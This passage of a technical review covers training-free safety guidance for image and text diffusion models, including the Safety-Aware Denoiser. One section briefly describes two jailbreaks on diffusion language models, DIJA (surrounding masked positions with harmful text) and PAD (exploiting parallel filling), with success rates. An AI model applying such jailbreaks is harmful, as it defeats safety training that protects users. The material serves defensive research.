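| E[g(x_0)] − g(E[x_0]) | ≤ L · m₁

L is the Lipschitz constant of the safety function, which is the most its value can change per unit of change in the image. m₁ is the average distance between the possible finished images and their mean. It is large early in generation, when many different images are still possible, and shrinks as the image takes shape.

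Suppose an image is a single number x, with harm h(x) = sigmoid(4(x − 1)), which rises from near 0 well below x = 1 to near 1 well above it. At an early step, the finished image will be 0 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. The true average harm is 0.21, but the average image is 0.4, which scores only 0.08, so the sampler underestimates the harm by more than half. At a later step, the possible images are 0.3 and 0.8, with the same probabilities. The average image is still 0.4 and scores 0.08, but the true average harm is now 0.11. The error bound L·m₁ is 0.64 at the early step and 0.16 at the later one, while the actual errors are 0.13 and 0.02.

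The same can happen with real images. If a noisy sample could become either a clothed or an unclothed figure, the clean estimate may be a blur in which a detector finds nothing.

One way to avoid the error is to score several possible images instead of their mean. Some researchers have added random noise to the clean estimate and averaged the scores of the noisy copies. Shen and colleagues argue that this fails for images. In a space with so many dimensions, almost all the noisy copies lie at the same distance from the clean estimate, on a thin shell that may not include any realistic picture.

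The bound is also limited because it applies to the score's value, whereas the sampler uses the gradient. Two functions can be close in value everywhere and still slope in different directions. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues give a related reason for correcting only above a threshold: the harm score may be unreliable for kinds of image that were rare in the scoring model's training data, and following its gradient there could destabilise the sampling.

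### A worked correction

The same one-number image shows what a single correction does. Suppose that ᾱ_t = 0.25, the noisy sample is 1 and the predicted noise is 0.5. The clean estimate is

x̂0 = (1 − √0.75 × 0.5) / √0.25 = 1.13

and its harm score is sigmoid(4 × 0.13) = 0.63.

The safety function is 1 − h. The gradient of its logarithm with respect to the clean estimate is −4h, or −2.52. If the predicted noise stays constant, raising x_t by 1 raises the clean estimate by 1/√0.25 = 2, so the gradient with respect to x_t is −5.05. With a guidance strength of 0.05, the corrected noise prediction is

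0.5 − 0.05 × √0.75 × (−5.05) = 0.7185

Putting this back into the formula for the clean estimate gives 0.76. The harm score falls to 0.27.

The predicted noise actually changes with x_t, the denoiser's input. If it rose by 0.5 for every unit increase in x_t, the factor of 2 would shrink to 1.13 and the correction would be weaker. In a real image, ignoring this dependence can also change the gradient's direction. Universal Guidance includes the dependence by computing gradients through the whole denoiser, which takes more computation than treating the noise as constant.

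The same strength has very different effects at different steps. The clean estimate shifts by the product of the strength, the gradient with respect to the clean estimate, and (1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t. That last factor is 3 in the example. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, it is about 12 at step 500 and about 0.1 at step 100. A fixed strength would therefore change the clean estimate most when that estimate is least reliable. Many methods vary the strength during sampling, and Shen and colleagues' analysis supports making it proportional to √ᾱ_t, which makes it smaller in the early steps.

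### Stronger corrections and their side effects

Bansal and colleagues found that guidance of this kind sometimes kept the image realistic but did not satisfy the guiding network. Simply increasing the strength made sampling unstable, because the image moved away from realistic pictures faster than the denoiser could bring it back. Their alternative, backward guidance, searches for a change Δ to the clean estimate that lowers the loss directly, then converts it into a change in the noise prediction:

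ε̃ = ε − √(ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t)) · Δ

In the worked example, Δ = −0.38 gives the same corrected prediction of 0.7185. The search does not involve the denoiser, so each gradient step takes less compute and the sampler can take several.

Universal Guidance often produced visible artefacts. Lowering the guidance strength did not solve this, because for complex guiding networks there was sometimes no setting that gave both a realistic image and a good match to the guidance target. Bansal and colleagues had more success with self-recurrence. After a guided step, the sampler adds fresh noise to return to the previous noise level, then repeats the step. This gives the denoiser more chances to remove the artefacts. For CLIP guidance on Stable Diffusion, they ran each step eight times, which required eight times as much denoiser computation.

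### Lowering the score without making the picture safer

Changes too small for a person to see can sharply change a neural network's output. A 512-by-512 colour image contains 786,432 numbers. Suppose each number is on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a detector's log-odds of nudity change by 0.0025 per unit of change in each number. Changing every number by one brightness level (1/255), each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces the log-odds by about 7.7. This is enough to lower the detector's confidence from 0.98 to about 0.02 while the picture looks the same.

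Guidance computes exactly the direction such a change requires. The denoiser offers some protection because it tends to remove patterns that do not belong in natural images, but it has little opportunity to remove those added by corrections in the last few steps.

Shen and colleagues found evidence of the problem in ordinary image generation. They used ResNet-50, a classifier trained on clean photographs, to guide a diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird", and recorded the classifier's loss at each step. The loss fluctuated early on and then fell quickly. It became low even in a run that failed to produce the bird, so a sampler that monitored only this loss would have missed the failure.

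They also examined the gradients without a diffusion model, by taking 1,000 gradient steps from a random background towards a class such as "goldfinch". The gradients of a noise-trained classifier produced something that resembled the bird, but those of the clean-image ResNet-50 did not produce a recognisable picture.

Their main remedy is random augmentation. The software makes several copies of the clean estimate, alters them by shifting, resizing, recolouring or cutting out patches, and averages the gradients from the copies. A pattern that misleads the classifier in one position is less likely to mislead it in every copy. With ten alterations, the goldfinch's colour and shape began to appear in the ResNet-50 test.

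Their other remedy, the Polyak step size, sets the guidance strength according to the size of the gradient. It divides the gradient by its squared length and multiplies by the length of the noise prediction, so that a very small gradient still produces a useful correction. This helps when the unguided image is far from the target. FreeDoM, an earlier method, struggled in one such case, turning faces to the left when the unguided faces mostly looked right.

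Shen and colleagues added both remedies to FreeDoM and tested the result on a face generator. The guiding network compared each face with a given segmentation map (an outline of the face's regions) or sketch. Lower values are better throughout.

| Method | Distance from map | FID, map guidance | Distance from sketch | FID, sketch guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Guidance | 2,247.2 | 39.91 | 52.15 | 47.20 |
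| FreeDoM | 1,657.0 | 38.65 | 34.21 | 52.18 |
| FreeDoM with both remedies | 1,575.7 | 33.31 | 30.41 | 41.26 |

The faces matched the target more closely and looked more realistic, which would be unlikely if the remedies had only lowered the score. In a test with text descriptions, Shen and colleagues guided generation with one version of CLIP and evaluated the images with another, to avoid rewarding images that merely exploited the first version's errors. Their method scored 27.7 on the second version, compared with 25.9 for FreeDoM and 25.7 for Universal Guidance. However, they conclude that misleading gradients cannot be eliminated completely without training.

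These experiments all guide an image towards a target, whereas safety guidance steers it away from one. This may make it easier to improve the score without removing the harmful content. The sampler has to add something the classifier recognises to raise the score for "indigo bird", but it can lower a nudity score just by disrupting a feature that the detector relies on.

Developers who can train a classifier have a stronger remedy. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes a classifier trained on noisy images and on images deliberately altered to mislead it. Human raters clearly preferred images generated with its guidance over those generated with Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier.

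More recent work has studied the same weakness in fine-tuning, where developers change a model's weights to raise a score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across many different scoring models, fine-tuned models consistently reached high scores with unrealistic images full of artefacts. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the effect to an adversarial attack. Its remedy, which resembles random augmentation, takes gradients from a smoothed version of the scoring model without retraining that model. Neither paper tests safety guidance during sampling, but both suggest that the problem persists with newer scoring models.

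### What changes when the sample is text

Some language models also use diffusion. A typical one starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps. At each step, the denoiser predicts a probability for every possible token (a word or word fragment) at every masked position, and the sampler fills in some of those positions.

Text is made of discrete tokens, so a sampler cannot change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. The clean estimate for text is a table of probabilities for the possible tokens at each position. A position that is half "knife" and half "spoon" is unlike anything in a text classifier's training data. Drawing actual tokens from the table gives the classifier the kind of input it was trained on, but the draw has no gradient.

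*Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines two established techniques to get round this. The Gumbel-Softmax trick adds random noise to the denoiser's logits (its raw scores for the tokens) and turns them into a soft, differentiable approximation of a random draw. A straight-through estimator then gives the scoring model the most likely token from that soft draw, but computes the gradient as if the model had received the soft version. The method averages the results over several draws instead of scoring the table of average probabilities. In a test on DNA sequences, scoring the table gave biased results even near the end of sampling, while using more draws steadily reduced the error.

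The gradient then changes the logits. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, lowering the first one's logit by 1 reduces its probability to 0.36. Dou and colleagues do not compute the gradient through the denoiser because they found its output could be 10,000 to 100,000 times as sensitive to some changes in its input as to others, which makes the gradient numerically unreliable. Changing the logits directly gave higher scores and reached them sooner.

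When the scoring model has no gradient, a variant of the method draws a group of complete sequences, scores them, and raises the probability of the tokens in the higher-scoring ones. In principle, a judge such as GPT-4o could guide a text model this way, but it would be slow, since the DNA experiments used 20 scores per step.

Dou and colleagues tested their method on DNA, proteins, molecules and images, but not on text safety. In the protein tests, a competing method that fine-tunes the generator was run without a penalty for straying from the original model. All of its sequences were predicted to be stable, but only 34% were predicted to fold into the required shape. The stability predictions came from a separate model kept for evaluation, so checking with a second scorer does not always show that the first one's scores are misleading.

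### The Safety-Aware Denoiser

*The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (Yusuf, Jiang and Park, 2026) avoids the gradient problem by using a collection of unsafe texts instead of a scoring model. The method (SAD) adapts an earlier image method to text. Collections larger than about 500 to 1,000 texts bring little further benefit.

At each step, SAD compares the partly written text with every reference, position by position, and gives more weight to references that share its tokens. The weighted references produce an "unsafe" set of token probabilities, p_unsafe, for each masked position. SAD then moves the model's own probabilities, p, away from them:

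p_safe = p + β · (p − p_unsafe)

The weight β grows as the text becomes more like the references. With the ideal β and exact probabilities, the formula gives exactly the prediction of a model trained only on safe texts. Calculating the ideal β would require going through all the safe training data at every step, so Yusuf and colleagues estimate it from the references and multiply the estimate by an adjustable strength.

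SAD also relaxes the comparison by giving mismatched tokens a small weight. Under the exact formula, one mismatch rules out a reference, and no references would remain after a few steps. SAD applies the correction to the logarithms of the probabilities, which keeps the results valid as probabilities. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the references give them 0.90 and 0.10, and β is 0.5, the correction lowers the first token's probability to 0.38.

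The comparison works by position, so it can miss a close match. If the model writes a sentence from a reference but starts it one token later, almost none of the positions match.

Yusuf and colleagues gave MDLM and a larger model, LLaDA, the openings of toxic passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, and used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the continuations. With references from the same collection as the prompts, SAD lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM and from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA. With references from two other collections, the rates were 32.8% and 33.4% for MDLM, and 17.6% and 16.0% for LLaDA. MDLM's continuations of harmless prompts stayed about as similar to the expected ones, except with one of the other collections, where similarity fell from 0.554 to 0.531.

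**Memorisation.** The references can also be private or copyrighted passages that a model should not reproduce. Yusuf and colleagues fine-tuned MDLM on Wikipedia articles, gave it the first 90% of each training passage and measured how much of the rest it reproduced, allowing for small differences in wording. Without SAD, the overlap was 18.59%. Stronger corrections reduced it, and continuing them until later in the process reduced it further. Similarity to the reference text fell only from 0.515 to 0.511. This is a favourable case for SAD because the developer knows exactly which passages to avoid.

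**Jailbreaks** are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Two of the attacks exploit diffusion specifically. DIJA surrounds masked positions with harmful text so that the model fills them in to fit, and PAD exploits the fact that the model fills many positions at once. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak prompts, and how often the models refused jailbreak prompts that used neither technique.

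| Model | PAD, without → with SAD | DIJA, without → with SAD | Refusals of plain jailbreaks, without → with SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 45.6% → 29.6% | 59.5% → 57.4% | 87.4% → 6.6% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 43.6% → 29.0% | 64.3% → 62.8% | 83.0% → 6.0% |
| Dream-Instruct | 15.4% → 14.8% | 61.7% → 54.8% | 83.2% → 40.7% |

SAD worked well against PAD on both LLaDA models. It did little against DIJA, perhaps because the harmful text is already in the prompt, which SAD does not change. These results are from the best settings that Yusuf and colleagues tried.

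With SAD, LLaDA-Instruct refused far fewer plain jailbreak prompts, yet the jailbreak success rate barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. The share of replies that were neither refusals nor harmful rose from about 8% to about 89%. Those replies could be helpful and harmless, or they could be evasive or incoherent text that the classifier does not flag. Yusuf and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judges may be sensitive to style, and they call for human evaluation. They also say that SAD in practice is "not a safety certificate", since it only approximates the exact formula and depends on how well the references cover the relevant harms.

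## Choosing what the gradient changes: image, clean estimate or prompt embedding

Safe Data Guidance (SDG) applies its safety correction to the noisy sample, x_t. The SFW sampler corrects the clean estimate, x̂0, and Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG) corrects the prompt embedding, c. All three methods score the clean estimate, so errors in that estimate affect all of them. They differ in how much of the system they must differentiate through, how they treat the prompt, and how much they depend on the exact shape of the score.

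In the formulas below, h is the harm score, g the safety function and ρ the guidance strength. The gradient is taken with respect to the variable in the subscript on ∇.

### SDG: changing the noisy sample

Na and colleagues built SDG by applying Universal Guidance to safety. It adds a safety gradient to the model's own gradient for the prompt:

∇_{x_t} log q(x_t | c) + ρ · ∇_{x_t} log g(x̂0)

In terms of predicted noise, this is the classifier guidance formula with log g(x̂0) in place of the classifier's log-probability:

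ε̂ = ε(x_t, c) − ρ · √(1−ᾱ_t) · ∇_{x_t} log g(x̂0)

One step runs as follows:

1. The denoiser predicts the noise, and the sampler computes the clean estimate.
2. The decoder turns the estimate into an image, and the scoring model computes g.
3. If the harm score exceeds the threshold, the software computes the gradient of log g with respect to x_t.
4. The sampler corrects the predicted noise and takes its usual step.

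The gradient has to pass through the denoiser as well as the scoring model and the decoder, because a change in x_t also changes the predicted noise. This takes a lot of memory, since the software must keep the denoiser's intermediate results until it has calculated the gradient.

SDG takes the logarithm of g, so some scores need converting first. If h is a summed detector confidence, it can exceed 1, making 1 − h negative. One solution is to set g = exp(−h). Then log g is −h, and SDG follows the negative gradient of the harm score.

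SDG does not change the prompt embedding, so a violent prompt keeps pulling the image back toward violent content, and the sampler may have to make much the same correction repeatedly.

### The SFW sampler: changing the clean estimate

The sampler from Carvajal Reyes and colleagues corrects the clean estimate directly when the harm score reaches a threshold η:

x̂0 ← x̂0 − ρ · ∇_{x̂0} log h(x̂0)

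One step runs as follows:

1. The denoiser predicts the noise, and the sampler computes the clean estimate.
2. The decoder turns the estimate into an image, and the scoring model computes h.
3. If h is at least η, the software computes the gradient of log h with respect to x̂0, and the sampler subtracts ρ times that gradient from x̂0.
4. The sampler adds noise back to the corrected estimate, using the original noise prediction.

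With the standard DDIM sampler, the last operation is

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε(x_t, c)

Here the gradient passes through only the scoring model and the decoder. *Dreamguider* (2024) points out that earlier loss-guided methods had to differentiate through the denoiser at each step. Skipping that step lets a developer use a denoiser that computes outputs but not gradients, such as one compiled for speed.

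The SFW sampler lowers the logarithm of harm, h, whereas SDG raises the logarithm of safety, g. If h is a probability and g is 1 − h, the SFW sampler divides the gradient of h by h, while SDG divides it by 1 − h. For an image with h = 0.95, SDG's gradient is therefore 19 times as large. If the SFW sampler used a probability, it would correct the most clearly harmful images relatively weakly. With CLIP similarity this hardly matters, because the scores that trigger a correction mostly lie in a narrow band just above 0.23.

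### The argument for staying near realistic images

The SFW update adapts a method called MPGD. *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata and colleagues, 2024) argues that changing the clean estimate can keep guided samples realistic.

Most arrays of pixels look like static. Realistic images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all arrays. At each noise level, noisy samples cluster on a shell around a scaled copy of that surface, and the denoiser was trained only on samples near these shells. A correction to the noisy sample x_t can push it off its shell, where the denoiser's predictions are unreliable. If the correction instead moves the clean estimate along the surface, the sampler can then add the right amount of noise to put the sample on the shell for the next noise level.

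Suppose an image has only two pixels and looks realistic when they are equal, so the realistic images form a line. The clean estimate is (0.6, 0.6), and the harm score depends only on the first pixel, so its gradient is (1, 0). A step of 0.2 against the gradient gives (0.4, 0.6), which is off the line. An autoencoder can prevent this. Its encoder averages the two pixels into one number, and its decoder copies that number to both pixels. If the software encodes and decodes the image before scoring it, the gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5). The same step now gives (0.5, 0.5), which is on the line.

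Latent diffusion models already include an autoencoder, and Carvajal Reyes and colleagues rely on it to keep the correction on the surface. The full argument has these conditions:

- Realistic images form a flat surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images.
- The denoiser is optimal, which in the proof means that it recovers the exact noise in every sample.
- The gradient at the clean estimate points along the surface.
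- The autoencoder that ensures this is perfect, so encoding and decoding a realistic image returns exactly the same image.

Real systems do not meet these conditions. Averaging two photographs rarely gives a realistic photograph, so the surface is not flat. Early in generation, the same noisy sample could correspond to many finished images, so no denoiser can recover the exact noise. *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion* (2024) also criticises MPGD for relying heavily on pretrained autoencoders.

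The guarantee is weaker still for latent models, because its proof assumes that every latent decodes to a realistic image. If that were true, any method that changes latents, including SDG, would produce realistic images, so the proof gives the SFW sampler no special advantage. The assumption is false for Stable Diffusion, which decodes a latent of pure random noise into a noisy picture. Even a perfect guarantee would cover only realism, and a harmful photograph is as realistic as a harmless one.

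Experiments by He and colleagues partly support the argument. They measured how far guidance deviated from the surface during sampling. A method that used the noisy-sample gradient deviated significantly at the start, and MPGD without an autoencoder deviated moderately towards the end. Adding an autoencoder nearly removed the deviation.

They also generated faces to match a reference person. The table compares versions of MPGD with FreeDoM, which changes the noisy sample. KID, like FID, measures the distance between generated and real images. Lower is better in both columns.

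| Method | Distance from reference face | KID |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.391 | 0.0442 |
| FreeDoM | 0.569 | 0.0452 |
| MPGD without an autoencoder | 0.516 | 0.0473 |
| MPGD, correcting the autoencoder's latent | 0.579 | 0.0445 |

Changing the clean estimate alone did not keep the faces realistic. The version without an autoencoder matched the reference best but had the worst KID. Correcting the latent brought KID almost back to the unguided level but made the match slightly weaker.

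The effect of guidance also depends on what the denoiser predicts. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared models that predict the noise, the velocity or the clean image. In one test, the models had the same architecture and training, and the "realistic" samples lay on two crossed lines in a 512-dimensional space. Under strong guidance, 93.3% of samples stayed near the lines when the model predicted the clean image directly, compared with 21.5% for velocity and 0.5% for noise. Stable Diffusion v1.4 predicts noise, so its early clean estimates are especially prone to large errors.

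Lee and Lee guided the noisy sample, so their result applies most directly to SDG. They also guided large image models towards particular bird species. At about the same classifier accuracy (26.6%), the noise-predicting model had an FID of 38.1 against real photographs of the species, compared with 32.9 for the model that predicted clean images. The models also differed in other ways, but the result shows that images from two models can score equally on a classifier and still differ in realism.

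Lee and Lee prefer guidance that fails "gracefully", meaning that the image misses its target but stays realistic. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because the image may still be harmful.

The SFW and SDG corrections may differ considerably early in generation, but they become more alike towards the end. He et al. show that, with suitably matched strengths, an MPGD update and a noisy-sample update differ by at most a constant times √(1−ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t. The constant reflects how strongly the predicted noise responds to x_t in ways that affect the score. The ratio, which also magnifies noise-prediction errors in the clean estimate, shrinks during sampling.

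### STG: changing the prompt embedding

STG moves the prompt embedding in the direction that makes the clean estimate safer:

c ← c + ρ · ∇_c g(x̂0)

One step runs as follows:

1. The denoiser predicts the noise using the current embedding, and the sampler computes the clean estimate.
2. The decoder turns the estimate into an image, and the scoring model computes g.
3. If the harm score reaches the threshold, the software computes the gradient of g with respect to c and adds ρ times that gradient to the embedding.
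4. The denoiser runs again on the same noisy sample with the new embedding, and the sampler uses this second prediction to take its step.
5. The sampler keeps the new embedding for the next step.

As with SDG, the gradient passes through the scoring model, the decoder and the denoiser. STG uses it to change the prompt embedding rather than the image, so the noisy sample changes only through ordinary denoising under the new embedding.

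This helps with prompts that ask for harmful content, because STG changes the prompt embedding that steers the image towards harm, and the change carries over to later steps. Classifier-free guidance also amplifies the correction. If STG changes only the prediction made with the prompt, the combined prediction changes by 7.5 times as much at the common guidance scale of 7.5.

STG adapts an earlier method for making images match their prompts more closely. Na, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adaptive Text Embedding for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call that method DATE. It searches for the best embedding within a distance ρ of the starting one. To first order, the answer is to move the full distance ρ along the gradient, so DATE divides the gradient by its length:

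c ← c + ρ · ∇_c g / ‖∇_c g‖

The STG paper's equations and algorithm omit this division, but its diagram of the method shows a normalised gradient. This affects the choice of ρ, which is the distance the embedding moves at each correction if the gradient is normalised. Otherwise, that distance also depends on how steep the score is.

DATE can begin each update from the original embedding or from the previous one. Starting from the original keeps the embedding within ρ of the user's prompt. Starting from the previous embedding allows a wider search, but the meaning may drift, so DATE adds a penalty for moving away from the original. STG's algorithm also starts from the previous embedding, but without the penalty. After 40 normalised corrections with ρ = 0.5, the embedding would be 20 from where it started if every correction pointed the same way, and about 3.2 if the corrections were all at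 right angles to each other.

In the DATE experiments, Na and colleagues found that corrections at different steps usually pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with about 85% of pairs having a cosine similarity below 0.1. Corrections for different images from the same prompt were also almost unrelated, with a similarity below 0.05. This suggests that rewriting the prompt once, before generation, could not reproduce the effect of these corrections. Corrections based on a safety score may be more alike, because many could share a direction such as "more clothing".

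DATE also compares changing the embedding with changing the noisy sample. On everyday captions, with CLIP similarity as the score and similar running times, DATE reached a similarity of 0.3237 and an FID of 17.90. Universal Guidance, which changes the noisy sample, reached 0.3216 and 18.56, and unguided Stable Diffusion v1.5 with the same number of steps reached 0.3204 and 18.66. The advantage is small and concerns image-text matching, not safety.

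### What Theorem 1 shows

Theorem 1 in the STG paper describes how changing the embedding affects the noisy sample. Let δ = ρ∇_c g be the change in the embedding. If δ is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

log q(x_t | c + δ) ≈ log q(x_t | c) + δ · ∇_c log q(x_t | c)

Taking the gradient of both sides with respect to x_t gives the theorem:

∇_{x_t} log q(x_t | c + ρ∇_c g) = ∇_{x_t} log q(x_t | c) + ∇_{x_t} [ρ ∇_c g · ∇_c log q(x_t | c)] + O(ρ²)

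The first term on the right is the ordinary prompt term, and the second is a new safety term. The O(ρ²) error shrinks with the square of the strength ρ, so halving a small ρ cuts the error to about a quarter.

The safety term contains the dot product of two directions in the embedding space. The first, ∇_c g, most improves the safety of the expected image. The second, ∇_c log q(x_t | c), most increases the likelihood of the current noisy sample. The product is large when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. To first order, STG therefore moves the sample towards images that the model would be likely to produce for a safer version of the prompt.

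Suppose the prompt is "a man holding a gun", and a safer embedding lies in the direction of "a man holding a phone". STG favours noisy samples that fit the phone description better than the gun description. SDG follows only the score, so it might blur the gun into a shape that the detector does not recognise, even if no prompt would normally produce that shape.

The theorem's safety term includes the effect of x_t on the embedding correction, because ∇_c g depends on the noisy sample. The sampler omits this effect because the denoiser treats the new embedding as fixed when it runs again. The safer-prompt interpretation still holds, but the equation does not describe the algorithm exactly, even for small ρ.

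The theorem also does not prove that the finished image is safe, or that STG samples from the correct safe distribution. Na and colleagues interpret exp(ρ∇_c g · ∇_c log q) as STG's version of the probability that an image is safe, but the theorem does not show that this equals the true probability.

The approximation holds only for small changes, and the theorem gives no threshold for how small they must be. Na and colleagues used strengths from 0.1 to 15, depending on the task. In the DATE experiments, larger values of ρ sometimes gave worse results. The researchers attribute this to errors in the same kind of Taylor approximation.

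The theorem also takes the safety function as given, so it does not protect against an inaccurate harm score. If CLIP associates a harmless object with violence, STG may remove the object and leave the violence.

Finally, the embedding must control the harm. If someone uploads a violent photograph and asks the model to make the colours warmer, much of the violence comes from the photograph, so changing the embedding for "warmer colours" may do little to remove it. The gradient with respect to c would then be small, and normalisation could make matters worse by scaling it up into a full-sized change to the embedding.

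### The two-dimensional example

Na and colleagues' two-dimensional example shows how the shape of a score affects SDG and STG. The prompt produces points around c = (1, 0) with a variance of 1, and the safest point is μ = (1, 2). The ideal safety function is

g(x) = exp(−½‖x − μ‖²)

To get the correct safe distribution, multiply the prompt's distribution by this function:

exp(−½‖x − c‖²) · exp(−½‖x − μ‖²) ∝ exp(−‖x − ½(c + μ)‖²)

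The result is a Gaussian centred at ½(c + μ) = (1, 1) with a variance of one half.

Na and colleagues' distorted function uses the fourth power of the distance instead of the square:

g̃(x) = exp(−½‖x − μ‖⁴)

This function ranks the points correctly but has the wrong shape. Multiplying the prompt's distribution by g̃ moves the peak from (1, 1) to about (1, 1.17) and makes the points vary less. SDG targets this new distribution when it uses g̃, so even a perfect sampler would give a biased result.

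The errors can be much larger during sampling. In this example, the clean estimate has a simple formula:

x̂0 = √ᾱ_t · x_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) · c

At a step where ᾱ_t = 0.25 and x_t = (0.5, 0), the clean estimate is (1, 0), the centre of the prompt's distribution. With the correct safe distribution, the estimate would be (1, 0.86). The table shows the clean estimate after one correction with each method.

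| Method | With the ideal function | With the distorted function |
|---|---|---|
| SDG, ρ = 1 | (1, 1.5) | (1, 12) |
| STG with a normalised gradient, ρ = 0.5 | (1, 0.38) | (1, 0.38) |
| STG with the raw gradient, ρ = 1 | (1, 0.15) | (1, 0.003) |

SDG overshoots even with the ideal function because it scores the average image instead of averaging the scores of all possible images. With the distorted function, whose logarithm is eight times as steep at (1, 0), SDG moves the clean estimate far beyond the safest point. The finished points do not end up near (1, 12) because the noisy sample moves only part of the way in a single step and later corrections pull it back.

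Normalised STG gives the same result with both functions. If two smooth scores rank all images the same way, their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length, and normalisation removes that difference. With the raw gradient, the distorted function makes the correction almost disappear, which is the opposite of its effect on SDG. This happens because STG takes the gradient of g̃ itself, and g̃ is nearly flat this far from the safest point. The distribution therefore stays close to the original and is almost as unsafe.

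When Na and colleagues ran the full sampling process, the distorted function affected STG less than SDG. They attribute this to STG's use of the model's likelihood. In this example, changing the embedding only moves the centre of the prompt's distribution, so each step's correction always corresponds to a prompt the model could receive.

STG is also inexact. If it moved the embedding to (1, 1) and kept it there, the samples would have the correct centre but a variance of 1 instead of one half. The example also gives the embedding unusually strong control over the image, since c directly sets the image's position. In a real model, the prompt only weakly affects many visual details.

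### Choosing between the three targets

Access to the denoiser may determine which method a developer can use. If the denoiser runs in software that cannot compute gradients, the developer can use the SFW sampler but not SDG or STG. STG also requires access to the prompt embedding during sampling. Some models have more than one prompt embedding. FLUX, for example, uses two text encoders, CLIP and T5.

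Memory also limits the choice of method. When He and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion towards an artistic style, MPGD used 15.5 GB, compared with 17.3 GB for FreeDoM and 10.8 GB without guidance. The saving over FreeDoM was modest but enough to fit the system on a 16 GB graphics card. MPGD matched the style more closely than FreeDoM but the prompt less closely, with a prompt similarity score of 26.6 compared with 30.1.

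Na and colleagues found that STG used 45.4 GB of memory with batches of four images, compared with 8.2 GB without guidance. Half precision reduced STG's memory use to 22.8 GB with little effect on safety. These figures are not directly comparable with He and colleagues', because the scoring models and batch sizes differ. SDG should need about as much memory as STG with the same scoring model, since both differentiate through the denoiser.

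If memory allows, STG is the better starting point for harms that come from the prompt, especially when the score is not a calibrated probability. With SDG, Na and colleagues used strengths ranging from 0.1 for nudity to 2,000 for an artist's style, so a strength that works for one score is little help in choosing one for another. SDG or the SFW sampler may suit harms that the prompt barely controls, such as those in an uploaded image.

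| | SDG | SFW sampler | STG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Noisy sample | Clean estimate | Prompt embedding |
| Access needed | Gradients through the scoring model, decoder and denoiser | Gradients through the scoring model and decoder; the denoiser's output | Gradients through the scoring model, decoder and denoiser; the prompt embedding |
| Memory | High | Lower | High, but half precision roughly halves it |
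| Faithfulness to the prompt | The prompt stays the same, but strong corrections can override it | The prompt stays the same, but strong corrections can override it | The image follows a nearby prompt, whose meaning can drift over many corrections |
| Dependence on calibration | High: the score should be proportional to the probability of safety | Moderate: the score must be positive, and its scale affects the size of each correction | Lower with a normalised gradient, though the threshold still depends on the score's scale |

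## Setting the threshold, strength and update frequency within a compute budget

Each correction in Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG) takes about four times as long as an ordinary denoising step. Correcting every image at every step would be slow and would needlessly alter harmless images. STG limits this with three settings. The update ratio γ sets the steps at which the sampler checks for harm. The threshold τ sets how high the harm score must be to trigger a correction, and the strength ρ sets how far each correction moves the prompt embedding.

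### The sampling loop

At each denoising step, the sampler does the following:

1. If the step falls outside the window set by γ, it takes an ordinary step without computing a harm score.
2. If the step falls inside the window, it scores the clean estimate.
3. If the score is below τ, it takes an ordinary step, using the noise prediction it already has.
4. If the score is at least τ, it corrects the prompt embedding and runs the denoiser again before taking the step.

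Here is an invented run with 50 steps, a window from step 5 to step 45 and a CLIP threshold of 0.20:

| Step | Harm score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not computed | Ordinary step |
| 12 | 0.16 | Ordinary step after scoring |
| 18 | 0.23 | Correction |
| 19 | 0.21 | Correction |
| 20 | 0.19 | Ordinary step after scoring |
| 47 | Not computed | Ordinary step with the embedding from step 19 |

The corrected embedding stays in use after the window closes, so guidance still affects the image in the last few steps even though the sampler no longer checks it.

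The threshold also determines when corrections stop. In the example, they end at step 20, when the score is just under 0.20, so they don't push it any lower. With a lower threshold, more images receive corrections, and each of those images receives more of them.

### What each setting saves

The update ratio and the threshold reduce computation in different ways. Outside the window, the sampler skips scoring. When the score is below the threshold τ, the sampler skips only the gradient and the second run of the denoiser, because it must compute the score to make the comparison. The strength doesn't directly affect computation time, since a large correction takes as long as a small one.

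Na and colleagues timed these operations for DATE, the method from which they developed STG. For a batch of four images, an ordinary step took 0.33 seconds. A correction added 1.35 seconds, of which the embedding update took 1.07 and the second denoiser run 0.28. DATE has no threshold, so these timings do not show how long scoring takes without a correction.

Total time for a batch is roughly

time ≈ T·a + n·b + k·d

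where T is the number of denoising steps, a the time for an ordinary step, n the number of steps the sampler scores, b the time to score, k the number of corrections and d the further time for each correction. Suppose that a is 0.33 seconds and that scoring takes 0.25 of the 1.35 seconds, leaving 1.10 for the rest. (The 0.25 is a guess for illustration.) With 50 steps, the totals are:

| Steps scored | No corrections | A correction at every scored step |
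|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26.5 s | 70.5 s |
| 20 | 21.5 s | 43.5 s |

The window limits how long a batch can take, and the threshold keeps harmless batches well below that limit. If 95% of batches need no corrections and the rest need one at every scored step, a batch with 40 scored steps takes 28.7 seconds on average. That is 12.2 seconds more than without guidance, including 10 seconds for scoring. A service with mostly harmless traffic would therefore save little time by raising the threshold further, and more by scoring fewer steps or using a faster detector.

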